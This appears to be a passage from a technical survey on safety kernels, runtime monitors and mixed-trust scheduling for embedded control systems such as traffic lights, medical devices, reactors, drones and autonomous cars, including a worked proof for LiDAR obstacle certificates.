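But the external unit can catch electrical faults that the kernel can't, because the kernel controls only the commands to the lamps. If a short circuit lights a green lamp while the kernel's record shows red, the record still satisfies *P*₁ even though the junction violates it. Ammann therefore wants both the kernel and the external unit. A safety case should probably cite both too, using the kernel to support a claim about the software and the external unit to support one about the wiring and the power supply.

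To show the kernel at work, Ammann used a faulty traffic-light program that Leveson, Cha and Shimeall had published in 1991. They had found the fault by fault-tree analysis, which starts from a hazard and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In the dangerous sequence, east–west goes yellow for one second, then red, and north–south goes green. Then north–south goes straight from green to red, with no yellow to warn drivers, and east–west turns green.

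The kernel rejects the command to turn north–south red, because that light was never yellow. If it enforced a yellow time of at least 3 seconds, as the standard requires, it would intervene earlier and refuse to end the east–west yellow after one second. The kernel stops every violation of *P* that other software attempts, including any caused by faults that fault-tree analysis misses. But the analysis found this fault before anybody installed the program, whereas the kernel would catch it only once the program was running at the junction. Ammann reasonably recommends using both.

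### Two machines and 85 policies

A traffic light is an easy case because almost everything in *P* is a command or a time. In the 1990s, Knight and Wika at the University of Virginia worked on two harder machines. For each, they listed the safety policies, meaning the rules that software must enforce to avoid a hazard.

Their first machine was an experimental neurosurgery device, the Magnetic Stereotaxis System. A surgeon uses it to move a small magnet, the "seed", through a patient's brain to a tumour, where it can deliver heat or drugs. Six superconducting coils around the head pull the seed along, and X-ray cameras track it. Knight and Wika identified 42 policies, including these:

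- The software may request a coil current only between −100 and +100 amps.
- An X-ray source must be off for 0.2 seconds before it comes on again.
- The total X-ray dose in an operation must stay below 100 millirem.
- If the seed moves faster than 2 millimetres a second, or the cameras lose it while it is moving, the coil currents must go to zero.

The second machine was the university's 2-megawatt research reactor, for which a preliminary count gave 43 policies. One was that the control rods must not come out faster than 1.5 millimetres a second. Others required a scram, an emergency shutdown in which the rods go into the core, if, for example, power rose above 125% of the maximum or coolant flow fell below 3,400 litres a minute.

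Rushby's first requirement shows which of these policies a kernel can guarantee on its own. The limits on current and X-ray timing concern only commands, so a kernel that issues the commands controls every variable. The policy on the seed's speed is different because the kernel controls the currents but gets the speed from X-ray images. It can guarantee only that the currents go to zero when the measured speed is too high. Knight (1993), in *Development of a Software Safety Process and a Case Study*, warned that an X-ray imager could fail by returning an outdated image. If it kept returning the same image, the seed would appear to be standing still even while moving. The cameras and the tracking software are therefore part of the trusted base for this policy, and the kernel also needs a way to tell that an image is fresh.

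One of the reactor's policies is that it must respond when someone adjusts its controls. No kernel can guarantee this. At best, a kernel can detect that the reactor hasn't responded and shut it down.

To find a pattern in the two lists, Knight and Wika drew a general fault tree for computer-controlled devices and sorted the policies by their place in it. This gave twelve categories: system operation, device operation, device failure, device input from software, software error, failure response, software input, sensor input, operator input, operator error, configuration or application data, and information for the operator. They report that both sets of policies fit the categories very well and differ mostly in details such as limits and times. However, they built the categories from the same two sets, so the fit is weak evidence that a third machine's policies would fit too.

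Wika and Knight (1994) chose six of the twelve categories for a prototype kernel, including system operation, device failure and software error. These are near the top of the fault tree and closest to the devices, which directly cause the injuries. The categories they left out, including operator input, configuration data and information for the operator, would in their view have brought less benefit and made the kernel more expensive, slower and harder to assure. *A Safety Kernel Architecture* describes their two criteria, which were how critical a policy is and whether enforcing it in the kernel keeps both the kernel and the application simple enough to verify.

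It was probably the right choice for the kernel, but it limits what a safety case can exclude. Knight had pointed out that a faulty display could injure a patient if the surgeon acted on wrong images. If the display showed the tumour a centimetre from its true position, the surgeon could move the seed into healthy tissue using only permitted speeds, currents and X-ray doses, and no device command would break a policy. A kernel would let the manufacturer leave the display software out of the argument about excessive speed, but that software would still be central to any argument that the seed goes to the right place.

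The coil calculation suits a small kernel better. Finding the currents needed to produce a required force is very complex, but calculating the force from given currents is simple. One of the 42 policies, the "reversal check", uses the simple calculation to confirm that the requested currents will move the seed within 5 degrees of the intended direction. The complex calculation can then stay outside the trusted base, but the simple one and its model of the coils must be inside.

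The Virginia researchers built a kernel of this kind. Knight reports in *Safety Analysis* that a program generated it from a formal specification of the policies, and that it showed "excellent performance" in tests with the neurosurgery software, though he gives no figures. A generator saves programming effort and makes the policies easier to review, but like a compiler, it becomes part of the trusted base unless somebody verifies the code it produces.

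Wika's 1995 dissertation, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, concludes from both case studies that a kernel can feasibly enforce "a significant set of safety policies", namely those directly related to the operation of devices. It can do so reliably despite certain component failures. This is a good result for a small program, though it falls well short of all 85 policies. The claim for the reactor is also qualified. *Enforcing safety policies in advanced digital reactor control systems*, a 1994 conference paper, states that if the kernel works correctly, the system will comply with the policies whatever "the majority of the software" does. The safety case still has to identify the remaining software, which that claim does not cover.

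### Commission and omission

When the faulty traffic-light program runs on top of the kernel, the kernel rejects its request to end the east–west yellow after one second. It then rejects the request to turn north–south green, because east–west isn't red. If the program ignores these rejections, east–west stays yellow and north–south stays red until the kernel accepts a later request. *P* is true throughout, but the traffic doesn't move properly. *P* also stays true if the program crashes during a north–south green, even though the light can then stay green all night.

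Rushby had explained why this happens. A kernel can influence the software above it only by withholding facilities. If the kernel offers no way to turn two conflicting lights green, and there is no other way, no software can do it. But offering a way to turn a light green doesn't make any software use it. A kernel can therefore exclude certain faults of commission, but not faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something it should. It can isolate programs from each other, limit how they communicate, or make them run in the order "ready, aim, fire", but it can't make them aim well.

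The formula has the same limit. If the other software does nothing, the sequence *α* stops growing and *P* stays true. This matters little for a machine that is safe when it does nothing, but several of the reactor's policies require a scram. If the scram depends on a request from the application, a kernel that only checks requests may never trigger it, even as the coolant flow falls.

### Giving the kernel a timer and a shutdown device

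A supporter of kernels can reply that the kernel doesn't have to wait for a request. It can have a timer that no other software can change, and sole control of a device that can shut the machine down. The timer starts the kernel ten times a second, and the kernel reads the coolant flow and releases the rods if the flow is below 3,400 litres a minute. None of this requires the application to do anything.

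A deadline also lets the formula cover some omissions. "The application will eventually adjust the regulating rod" is never false at any particular moment, because the adjustment could always come later. The reactor's actual policy is that the rod must be adjusted at least once a second, and a kernel can detect when a second has passed. Let *n* be the number of timer ticks since the last adjustment, with ten ticks a second. Each adjustment sets *n* to 0 and each tick adds 1. When *n* reaches 10, the kernel releases the safety rods. The new predicate is

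*n* < 10, or the safety rods are released.

The predicate is true at the start, when *n* = 0. An adjustment keeps it true, and so does a tick, because the tick that brings *n* to 10 also releases the rods. Restarting the reactor must set *n* back to 0. Because the tick is included as an operation, the predicate holds for every sequence of operations, including one in which the application never acts again.

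The kernel now guarantees a shutdown if no adjustment comes, but it still doesn't guarantee the sensible adjustment every second that the operators wanted. An application that sends an adjustment of zero every second would keep the reactor running without controlling it. To prevent that, the kernel would need either another rule, such as a limit on power, or the control algorithm itself, which the designer hoped to leave out. Rushby considered whether a kernel might enforce "positive" properties by providing the only way to achieve a behaviour, and thought this a second-order effect. The timer does more than he suggested, but only by replacing the required action with a simpler one that the kernel can carry out itself.

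This arrangement adds the timer, the flow sensor and the release mechanism to the trusted base. It also adds the release mechanism's power supply, unless the rods fall when the power fails. The safety case also needs evidence that the kernel gets control of the processor when the timer fires, which the traffic-light proofs didn't need.

The shutdown also has to be safe, and this can need extra code. In the neurosurgery device, the policy is to set the coil currents to zero if the seed moves too fast. Knight warned that inappropriate current changes could quench the coils, making them suddenly lose superconductivity, and could damage the cooling equipment. If the currents have to be reduced gradually to avoid this, the code that controls the reduction belongs in the kernel, and somebody has to show that the seed still stops soon enough.

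Some machines cannot be shut down safely. Rushby's main example is aircraft flight control, which has no safe alternative to normal service. On an aircraft, a timer could only hand over to another controller that can fly the aircraft, as in Simplex, and that controller would have to be in the trusted base.

Adding timers and backup functions without limit would also undo the kernel's main advantage. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) complained that security kernels that perform all the trusted functions tend to become large, complex and unstructured. The reactor largely avoids this because its scram policies all end in the same action. One timer and one release mechanism can serve them all, and each further policy needs only a sensor and a comparison. A machine that needs a different response to each hazard, such as a car that must brake for one obstacle but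 keep moving to clear a railway crossing, would need separate trusted code for each response, as well as code to choose between them.

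## The case for giving the trusted part priority over the hardware

In the reactor example, the kernel's timer lets it order a shutdown without waiting for a request. This works only if the timer fires on time and the kernel then gets the processor. Protecting the kernel's memory guarantees neither, so some designers argue for giving the trusted part priority access to the hardware.

### Why protecting memory is not enough

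Memory protection stops untrusted software from altering the trusted code, but it doesn't ensure that this code runs. If an untrusted operating system controls which program runs next, it can keep the monitor waiting. Untrusted software with enough privileges can also switch off interrupts (the signals that make a processor pause its current work to handle something else), keep the connection to a sensor busy, or slow down the whole processor. A delay like this made the delivery robot hit its obstacle.

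Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Demo*, tested how much damage a slower processor can do to a simulated drone. The drone's computer used TrustZone, an ARM processor feature that provides a protected mode with its own memory. The usual TrustZone software keeps secrets and prevents tampering, but does not guarantee that programs finish on time. An attacker who had taken over the ordinary operating system halved the processor's clock frequency without needing access to protected memory. The drone's positioning software could no longer finish its work on time, and the drone strayed more than 3 metres off course, far enough to crash into factory machinery.

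Designers can give the trusted base exclusive ownership of a device, so that only the base can send it commands. This supports the claim of complete mediation. Habeeb and Chen (2026), in *Ringmaster*, built a quadcopter whose autopilot receives commands over a serial cable from a small companion computer. They confirmed that any program on that computer could crash the drone by sending a command to disarm the motors. If the trusted base owns the serial port, other programs can't send that command. Ownership also supports the fallback action, because the base doesn't have to wait for an untrusted device driver to release control of the brakes.

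When the trusted part has work to do, priority on the processor lets it run ahead of untrusted software. This supports the part of the isolation claim about delay and starvation. But a monitor can't use its priority unless something wakes it, so the base also needs a timer that untrusted software can't reprogram and an interrupt that it can't switch off. These protections support the isolation claim too, and the base needs them to carry out a fallback action when no command arrives.

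None of this is evidence that the trusted part is sufficient or correct. If someone has entered too short a stopping distance, a monitor whose commands always take priority will still brake too late.

### Mixed-trust computing

*Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems*, by de Niz, Andersson and colleagues (2019), gives the fullest treatment of priority. They object that verified hypervisors normally keep trusted and untrusted software completely apart. If the safety case requires verified driving, a verified component then has to drive, which rules out a learned driver because they knew of no effective way to verify one. Their framework instead lets the untrusted component drive and puts trusted code around it within the same task. A task is a job that the computer repeats at a fixed period, such as choosing a speed ten times a second.

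The designer begins with the safe states, written *φ*, in which the harm hasn't happened. A machine can be in a safe state and still be certain to crash, so the designer also needs the enforceable states, written *C*φ. Let *R*(*α*, *s*) be the set of states that the machine might be in one period after taking action *α* in state *s*. (Here *α* is an action, not an error probability.) *C*φ is then the largest set of safe states for which

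for every *s* in *C*φ, there is an action *α* with *R*(*α*, *s*) ⊆ *C*φ.

So from any enforceable state, at least one action is sure to lead to another enforceable state.

Suppose the delivery robot has a period of 0.1 seconds and, for simplicity, brakes that take hold immediately. At 2 metres a second it needs 1 metre to stop. Half a metre from a wall at that speed, it is in a safe state because it hasn't touched anything, but the state isn't enforceable. At 1.3 metres from the wall it can carry on for another period, which leaves it at 1.1 metres. It then has to brake, because carrying on would leave it at 0.9. *C*φ serves the same purpose as the recovery region in Simplex, except that Simplex defines its region by what one particular controller can do.

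Two pieces of trusted code keep the machine inside *C*φ. The logical enforcer checks whether the action proposed by the untrusted controller is on its list of safe actions for the current state. If it is, the enforcer passes it on, and otherwise it substitutes one from the list. If the temporal enforcer has received no approved action by a time *E* after the period began, it issues a default action, *α*ᴛ, such as braking or hovering. It doesn't check the state, so *α*ᴛ has to be safe from every state in *C*φ, which is hard to achieve with a single action on a real machine.

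If the machine starts in *C*φ and one of the enforcers supplies the action in every period, it stays in *C*φ indefinitely, by the same kind of induction as in the traffic-light kernel. De Niz and colleagues list five conditions that the implementation has to meet for this to hold:

- C1: Each task produces an output in every period.
- C2: It produces only one output in a period.
- C3: The output comes from the logical enforcer or the temporal enforcer.
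- C4: If the logical enforcer approved the output, the task read the sensors, worked out the action and sent it within a single period.
- C5: The temporal enforcer runs at time *E* and finishes before the period ends.

C3 amounts to complete mediation, and C1 and C5 depend on isolation in time. C4 is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the logical enforcer approves a command to carry on, but the operating system suspends the task before the task can send it. The temporal enforcer then applies the brakes. In the next period, the task resumes and sends the old command. Its approval is genuine but out of date, because the robot is now closer to the wall. To prevent this, a small piece of trusted code discards any output that a task sends after *E*.

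The two enforcers get different protection. The logical enforcer can't check a proposal until it receives one, and an untrusted controller can withhold its proposal indefinitely, so guaranteeing the enforcer processor time wouldn't help. De Niz and colleagues therefore leave the logical enforcer in the same virtual machine as the controller (a simulated computer in which a hypervisor runs an ordinary operating system such as Linux). The hypervisor protects only the enforcer's memory. A lack of processor time can stop the enforcer from producing an answer, but it can't make the enforcer produce a wrong answer.

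The temporal enforcer handles the case where no answer arrives, so it has to run on time. It can do this because it doesn't depend on the controller. It runs inside the hypervisor, with priority over all the software in the virtual machine, and uses a hardware timer that the virtual machine can't access. The hypervisor also takes control first when the computer powers on, so the temporal enforcer works even if Linux never starts.

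With this division, the only application code that needs guaranteed time is a short routine that sends a fixed command. But the logical enforcer, like Simplex, needs the machine's true state, and it can't safely get that from a driver that Linux controls.

### A schedule for two tasks

*E* is calculated from how long the trusted code might take to respond. Suppose a robot's computer has two tasks, steering and speed control, each with a period of 100 milliseconds and a deadline at the end of the period. The trusted part of the steering task takes 5 milliseconds and has higher priority than the trusted part of the speed task, which takes 10 milliseconds. Once either trusted part has started, nothing can interrupt it. De Niz and colleagues chose this rule because uninterrupted code is easier to verify.

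Under this rule, a high-priority trusted part may still have to wait for a low-priority one that has already started. The worst-case response time *R* of a trusted part is the longest time from when its timer goes off to when it finishes. Here each trusted part runs at most once in the busy stretch, so *R* is the running time of the longest lower-priority trusted part, plus the running times of all the higher-priority ones, plus the part's own running time.

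| Task | Own running time | Longest wait | *R* | *E* = *D* − *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 5 ms | 10 ms, if the speed task's trusted part has just started | 15 ms | 85 ms |
| Speed | 10 ms | 5 ms, while the steering task's trusted part goes first | 15 ms | 85 ms |

The deadline, *D*, is 100 milliseconds, so both timers go off 85 milliseconds into the period, and the untrusted parts have to finish by then. A later *E* might let a trusted part miss its deadline, while an earlier one would give the untrusted part less time without helping the trusted part. *Mixed-Trust Scheduling*, an earlier paper from the same group by de Niz, Andersson and colleagues, sets *E* as late as possible for this reason, but warns that a late *E* for one task can hurt lower-priority tasks.

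The untrusted parts must also finish on time. Suppose each needs at most 40 milliseconds and steering again goes first. The speed task's untrusted part may have to wait 40 milliseconds for the steering task's untrusted part and another 5 for that task's trusted part, since the two tasks needn't start their periods together. If it then runs for the full 40 milliseconds, it finishes after 85, exactly at its deadline. If either untrusted part needed one more millisecond, the schedule would fail the test.

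The calculation assumes that every trusted part might have to run in every period. This is reasonable even when failures are rare, because the untrusted parts share an operating system and all fail together if it crashes.

It also assumes that the running times of the trusted parts are right. A scheduler suspends any untrusted part that overruns its budget, but nothing enforces the budgets of the trusted parts. If the speed task's trusted part really takes 12 milliseconds instead of the assumed 10, *R* is 17 for both tasks. The timers still go off at 85 milliseconds, so either trusted part may finish at 102, which is too late. The safety case therefore needs evidence for the 10-millisecond running time as well as for the logic of the code. The analysis covers only single-core computers, which avoids contention between cores for shared memory that can make such running times hard to establish.

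### Tests on a Raspberry Pi and a simulated drone

De Niz and colleagues implemented the framework on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. They used only one of its four cores, to match the analysis. The hypervisor was uberXMHF, and earlier work had verified its memory isolation.

In one test, the untrusted part of a task with a period of 100 milliseconds used up its budget of 20 milliseconds without finishing. The scheduler suspended it, and the task's trusted part started 80 milliseconds after the period had begun and ran for about 8 milliseconds. In a harsher test, two tasks with periods of 1 and 2 seconds ran normally until a deliberate kernel panic crashed the whole guest operating system at about 4.1 seconds. Neither untrusted part ran again, but both trusted parts kept running once every period until the recording ended.

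Two consecutive outputs can be almost two periods apart without breaking C1. In the recording, the 1-second task last finished normally at 3.32 seconds, and its trusted part first ran at 5.15 seconds, 1.83 seconds later. Each period still had one output, but the first came near the start of its period and the second at the very end of the next. In the schedule above, a planner might finish 5 milliseconds into one period and the trusted part 100 milliseconds into the next, a gap of 195 milliseconds, during which the delivery robot travels 39 centimetres. A designer who calculates *C*φ as though commands arrived every 100 milliseconds would get the stopping distance wrong.

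In the drone test, a Raspberry Pi sent a velocity command every 50 milliseconds to a separate flight controller running PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. A logical enforcer kept the drone inside a virtual fence, and the trusted part in the hypervisor sent a velocity of zero, meaning hover, whenever the mission software failed to send a command. The flight computers were real, but the drone was simulated. De Niz and colleagues report that the enforcers prevented drone failures under both temporary and permanent faults, but they don't say how many faults they tried. The test reasonably demonstrates that the parts work together, but it can't establish worst-case times. PX4 also has to turn the zero-velocity command into a stable hover, so an argument that the drone is safe has to count PX4 as part of the trusted base.

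### Separate hardware and protected modes

A designer can avoid most of the scheduling problem by giving the trusted part its own processor. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (2009), Bak, Chivukula and colleagues pointed out that the usual Simplex design leaves a machine exposed to errors in the operating system and the microprocessor, even with a verified safety controller. Their System-Level Simplex moves the safety controller to separate hardware, so an operating system that crashes or hogs its own processor can't delay the controller.

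Bak and colleagues applied the design to an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to keep balanced upright, and to a heart pacemaker. Switching off either machine does not make it safe, so the safety controller has to keep it working through a fault. They injected faults into the pendulum's software controller and operating system, and the design withstood them. For the pacemaker, they compared the safety guarantees with those of an earlier device.

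Separate hardware probably gives the simplest isolation argument, because there is no shared schedule to analyse. The manufacturer has to pay for the extra hardware, and the safety case still has to show that the safety controller can take over the motors and that one power failure won't disable both sides. Bak and colleagues also generate the hardware design from a checked description of the architecture, so their generator needs the same scrutiny as the one that produced the Virginia kernel.

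*RT-TEE* (2022), by Wang, Li and colleagues, keeps everything on one chip and guarantees processor time and device access inside TrustZone's protected mode. It needs hardware that can isolate devices as well as memory, a secure timer that takes the processor back from untrusted software, and a clock that untrusted software can't change. Wang and colleagues use a drone demonstration to explain its two layers of scheduling. A trusted top layer divides the processor's time between the protected and ordinary modes, and each mode has its own scheduler for its share. The ordinary mode's scheduler is complicated, but it can stay outside the trusted base because it can only misuse its own share.

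RT-TEE uses two monitors to control access to devices. One checks which device a command addresses and what values it contains, and the other limits how long an untrusted task can keep a device busy. When Wang and colleagues repeated their attack on the drone, the first monitor blocked attempts to lower the processor's frequency while critical tasks were running, and the position error stayed small.

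Despite years of work on such designs, Habeeb and Chen found it hard to name real products that use TrustZone to guarantee that anything runs on time. From what they could see, manufacturers mostly use it for secure start-up and cryptography. Habeeb and Chen attribute this to inconvenience, because protected programs with guaranteed time usually have no file system or network, and adding these to the trusted base would make it enormous.

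Ringmaster, their January 2026 design, lets a protected program use Linux for these services without depending on it. The program puts a request, such as "write this to the log", into a queue in shared memory and keeps working. When the result is ready, Linux puts it into another queue. If the result never comes, the program loses the log entry but is not delayed. A small trusted operating system does the scheduling, interrupts Linux when it has used up its time budget, and owns the devices that the safety argument depends on.

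Habeeb and Chen tested this on their quadcopter, with a path planner that used a laser range sensor to avoid an obstacle that came into view during the flight. When the planner ran as an ordinary Linux program, killing it made the drone fail the test. When it ran under Ringmaster, they killed the program that connects it to Linux, exhausted Linux's resources and crashed Linux, and the drone still avoided the obstacle every time. The test used a near miss rather than a real collision course.

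This protects the planner from Linux, but it doesn't protect the drone from the planner's mistakes. Mixed-trust computing checks each action in case the planner is wrong, whereas Ringmaster relies on the programmer having written the protected program correctly. A manufacturer who doesn't want the safety case to depend on a learned planner would still have to add a monitor. The trusted base is also larger than a separation kernel. It has about 28,000 lines of C plus a 1,200-line library, which makes it far smaller than Linux, at nearly 40 million lines, but about three times the size of seL4. Habeeb and Chen tested their code instead of proving it correct.

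### When trusted code stops the clock

Priority can also cause failures. Many small computers run a real-time operating system, which starts tasks at set times and keeps time by counting regular interrupts called ticks. On the same chip, trusted code may do security work that is unsafe to interrupt. For example, if malware could run halfway through a software update, it could alter the code that the update had just installed. So the trusted code switches off the operating system's interrupts, including the tick, until it has finished.

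Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*, worked out what this does to the clock. The hardware can remember only one waiting tick. If the trusted code runs for a time *A*, starting a time *u* after the last tick, and ticks come every *T*, the number of lost ticks is

⌊(*u* + *A*)/*T*⌋ − 1,

or zero if that is negative. The brackets mean rounding down. With a tick every 0.1 milliseconds, trusted code that starts 0.05 milliseconds after a tick and runs for 0.38 covers four ticks. The operating system receives one of them and loses three, so its clock is now 0.3 milliseconds slow, and it never catches up.

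The losses in practice were much larger. Both operating systems tested, FreeRTOS and Zephyr, lost about 2.9 seconds of clock time during the installation of a 128-kilobyte update. A check of the installed software for signs of tampering caused a loss of more than 0.2 seconds. Short interruptions also add up. In a test with a motor speed controller, trusted code made the controller's clock miss one tick every 10 milliseconds. The controller fell about 100 milliseconds behind over ten seconds, and the average speed error rose from 1.07 to 4.11 radians per second. The controller raised no alarm because it was on time by its own clock.

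Joia Neto and colleagues fix the clock by having the trusted code count the ticks that arrive while it is running. Before it returns the processor to the operating system, it updates the system's clock and timers and wakes any tasks that are due. This took 118 lines of code for FreeRTOS and 280 for Zephyr, and in every test the clock stayed within one tick of the correct time. But the added code ties the trusted base to the internal layout of an untrusted operating system. It also follows pointers that an attacker could have altered, so it must check each one first.

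The time is still lost even if the clock is correct, and Joia Neto and colleagues state that their fix doesn't make an impossible schedule achievable. The delivery robot would travel 5.8 metres during a 2.9-second update. Unless the monitor can interrupt the update, nothing would check the way ahead, so the robot should be stationary before an update begins.

Another approach is to let the security work be interrupted. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) does this for a service that proves to a remote computer that a device ran a particular program. Earlier versions of the service had to suspend everything else until the program finished. This one lets the operating system interrupt the program as usual, while trusted code checks for any attempt to tamper with it while it is paused. The approach suits security work that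 can wait, but it wouldn't suit a trusted part that has to brake by a deadline.

### What priority costs

The schedule above sets aside 15 milliseconds in every 100 for trusted parts that may never run. Other software can use the time when they don't, but the designer can't guarantee it to anything with a deadline. To measure how quickly this becomes a problem, De Niz and colleagues generated random sets of tasks, 100,000 for each data point, and checked how many had a workable schedule. With ten tasks, and trusted parts that took up a tenth of the running time, some sets had no workable schedule once the tasks needed just over 20% of the processor. When the total load was kept at 80% and the number of tasks increased, the proportion of sets with a workable schedule fell to zero at about 115 tasks.

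Tasks with short periods cause most of these failures. Suppose the robot gets a third task, which adjusts the motor current every 10 milliseconds. The trusted parts of the steering and speed tasks can run back to back for 15 milliseconds, so the motor task can miss a whole period. Raising its priority wouldn't help, because nothing can interrupt a trusted part that has started. Giving priority to the two safety functions has therefore made the motor task unreliable, and that task may matter for safety too. The designer could split the trusted parts into shorter pieces or move the motor task to another processor.

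Each visit to the protected mode also takes time. Hasan and Mohan (2023), in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, built a small rover whose controller runs every 200 milliseconds and sends four commands to the motors. With all four checked inside TrustZone, the controller needed 261 milliseconds and missed its deadline. They therefore checked only two of the four, chosen at random so an attacker couldn't predict which, and the controller finished in time.

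Random checks may well deter an attacker, but they don't support an exclusion argument. If each harmful command has an even chance of escaping the check, the base has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching ten in a row, and the rover can send ten in two seconds. The safety case would therefore have to include a claim about how often the untrusted software sends harmful commands. A manufacturer in this position needs a faster processor or a check that takes less computation.

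Device drivers are the hardest part of the trusted base to keep small. A base that owns a device needs the software to operate it, and drivers can be large. RT-TEE keeps them small by recording the messages a driver sends to a device and replaying them later, which works because a control program usually uses its devices for the same few operations. Ringmaster puts only simple connections in the base, such as serial ports and the CAN bus that links the electronics in a car, and Habeeb and Chen found that the drivers for these connections are often small. The delivery robot's range sensor and brakes could probably use connections like these. Keeping the base small is much harder for a car with several cameras, because the base would need the camera drivers as well as the perception software.

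## The case for having the trusted part check evidence supplied by the untrusted part

Jackson and colleagues designed certified control to keep a car's perception software out of the trusted base. The monitor checks evidence from the untrusted controller instead of interpreting the scene itself.

### Three demands on a monitor

Jackson and colleagues want a car's monitor to be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive, but argue that it cannot be all three if it interprets the scene for itself. A verifiable monitor is small and simple enough for formal verification or exhaustive testing. A tolerant one intervenes only when the proposed action is a safety risk. A sensitive one keeps the vehicle safe across a wide range of typical conditions. It is easy to achieve just one of the last two, since a monitor that never lets the car move is sensitive and one that never brakes is tolerant.

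Their main example is a LiDAR scanner in snow. LiDAR sends out laser beams and measures how far each one travels before something reflects it. In snow, some beams hit flakes close to the car. Suppose flakes account for 15% of the readings from the road ahead, while a motorcycle on a clear day accounts for 8%. A simple monitor might brake when the share of close readings passes some threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the car brakes for the motorcycle but also brakes on an empty road whenever it snows. With a threshold of 20%, it keeps driving in snow but hits the motorcycle. No threshold works for both, because the snow produces more close readings than the motorcycle does. The monitor could filter out the flakes first, but then somebody has to verify the filter, and a crude filter may remove real obstacles too.

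Existing systems also lack at least one of these properties. Automatic emergency braking uses radar and can be fairly simple, but it may brake too late to avoid a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances, can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it gets the positions of other road users from the car's full perception system.

### Whether simple perception could be enough

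This argument rests on examples, and not everyone accepts it. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) defend a monitor that does its own simple perception, using a geometric obstacle detector that runs alongside the car's neural networks. (Lui Sha, who devised Simplex, is a co-author.) The detector works upwards through the laser readings in each direction and reports an obstacle where the slope between readings changes by more than 10 degrees. Because the rule is simple, they can prove how tall an obstacle must be for the detector to find it at a given distance. For their simulated car and an obstacle 0.75 metres tall, this guarantees a stop at speeds up to 17.7 metres a second (64 kilometres an hour).

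They also ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public recordings. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison confirmed that the detector had found 7,402. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found those too. In 153 cases the human-drawn label was too large or out of place, and in 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two.

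This is good evidence that simple perception can be sensitive in clear weather. But the proof excludes rain, fog, dust, smoke and transparent surfaces, and it doesn't cover the steps that reduce false alarms, so tolerance is unproven. The monitor also no longer intervenes once the neural networks have detected the obstacle, even if the car then hits it, so a safety case would still have to trust the planner to avoid detected obstacles. Bansal and colleagues have narrowed the conflict between the three properties, but it appears unchanged in snow.

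### Finding and checking

An answer can be much easier to check than to find, as with the coil currents in the neurosurgery device, and certified control relies on this. In an earlier outline of the approach, Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues argue that the monitor can be smaller and simpler than the controller because a certificate is usually much harder to generate than to check.

A certificate contains the proposed action, such as driving on at the current speed, and some signed sensor data. A signature here is a short code that the sensor computes from a reading and a secret key, so that the monitor can detect any change to the reading. The certificate may also say what the monitor should infer from the data, for example that the nearest obstacle is at least 20 metres away. (The word has another meaning in control theory. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025)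 is about learned mathematical functions that serve as safety certificates for a controller, not packages of sensor data.)

In snow, the controller can use any filter, including a neural network, to discard the readings it attributes to flakes. It then sends the monitor a selection of the readings whose laser beams passed between the flakes. The monitor does not have to model snow, because each of these readings is physical evidence that nothing blocked the straight line from the scanner to the point of reflection. If there are enough of these lines, close enough together, no large obstacle can fit between them.

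The controller might mistake a branch for snow and discard the readings from it, but this leaves a hole in the evidence, and the monitor rejects certificates with large holes. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* (Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, 2021) gives the general principle that only the presence of readings may count as evidence, never their absence. Omitting readings can therefore only weaken the controller's case.

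### The LiDAR certificate

The certificate that Jackson and colleagues worked out in most detail supports the claim that no obstacle lies within the car's stopping distance. It arranges the selected readings in horizontal rows and gives a height for each row. The monitor imagines an upright plane across the lane at the stopping distance and works out where each beam crosses it. It then makes three kinds of check:

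- Distance: every reading comes from at least the stopping distance away.
- Spread: the rows reach from one side of the lane to the other, and their heights run from the top of the region to the bottom.
- Density: neighbouring readings in a row are no farther apart than a set maximum, neighbouring rows are no farther apart than another, and no reading strays too far from its row's height.

A lemma about points on a line connects these checks to obstacles. Let *δ* be the maximum spacing. If the first reading is within *δ* of the left edge, the last is within *δ* of the right edge, and each reading is within *δ* of the next, then every stretch of the line longer than *δ* contains at least one reading.

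To prove it, take any stretch between the edges that runs from *x* to *x*′ and is longer than *δ*.

1. If the first reading is at *x* or to the right of it, it is inside the stretch. It lies within *δ* of the left edge, and *x* is no farther left than that edge, so the reading is less than *δ* past the start of a stretch longer than *δ*, or exactly *δ* past it.
2. If the first reading is to the left of *x*, move along the row to the first reading that reaches or passes *x*. The one before it was to the left of *x*, and the step between them was at most *δ*, so the new reading can't have jumped past *x*′.
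3. The row can't end before it reaches *x*. The last reading is within *δ* of the right edge, and *x* is farther from that edge than *δ*.

Suppose a lane is 1 metre wide, *δ* is 0.25 metres, and the readings are 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85 metres from the left edge. The row passes. A box spanning 0.40 to 0.70 metres would have blocked the beam at 0.60, and the distance check shows that nothing blocked it, so the box isn't there. The certificate can't rule out a post spanning 0.40 to 0.55 metres, because the post would block no beam in the row. If the controller wrongly discards the reading at 0.60, the gap grows to 0.50 metres and the monitor rejects the row.

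An obstacle closer than the stopping distance blocks a part of the plane wider than itself, just as a hand near a lamp casts a large shadow. So the argument also holds for such obstacles if they are between the scanner and the lane region on the plane.

### Gaps in the argument

That last condition matters because the beams spread out from a single scanner. With a stopping distance of 10 metres and a lane 3 metres wide, the beams in the certificate cover only the middle 1.5 metres of the lane at a distance of 5 metres. A person who steps out at that distance, a metre to the right of centre, may be in the path of the car's right wing but outside the area the beams cover. The beams would have covered a stationary obstacle at that spot earlier, when the car was farther away, but they might never cover someone who walks in from the side.

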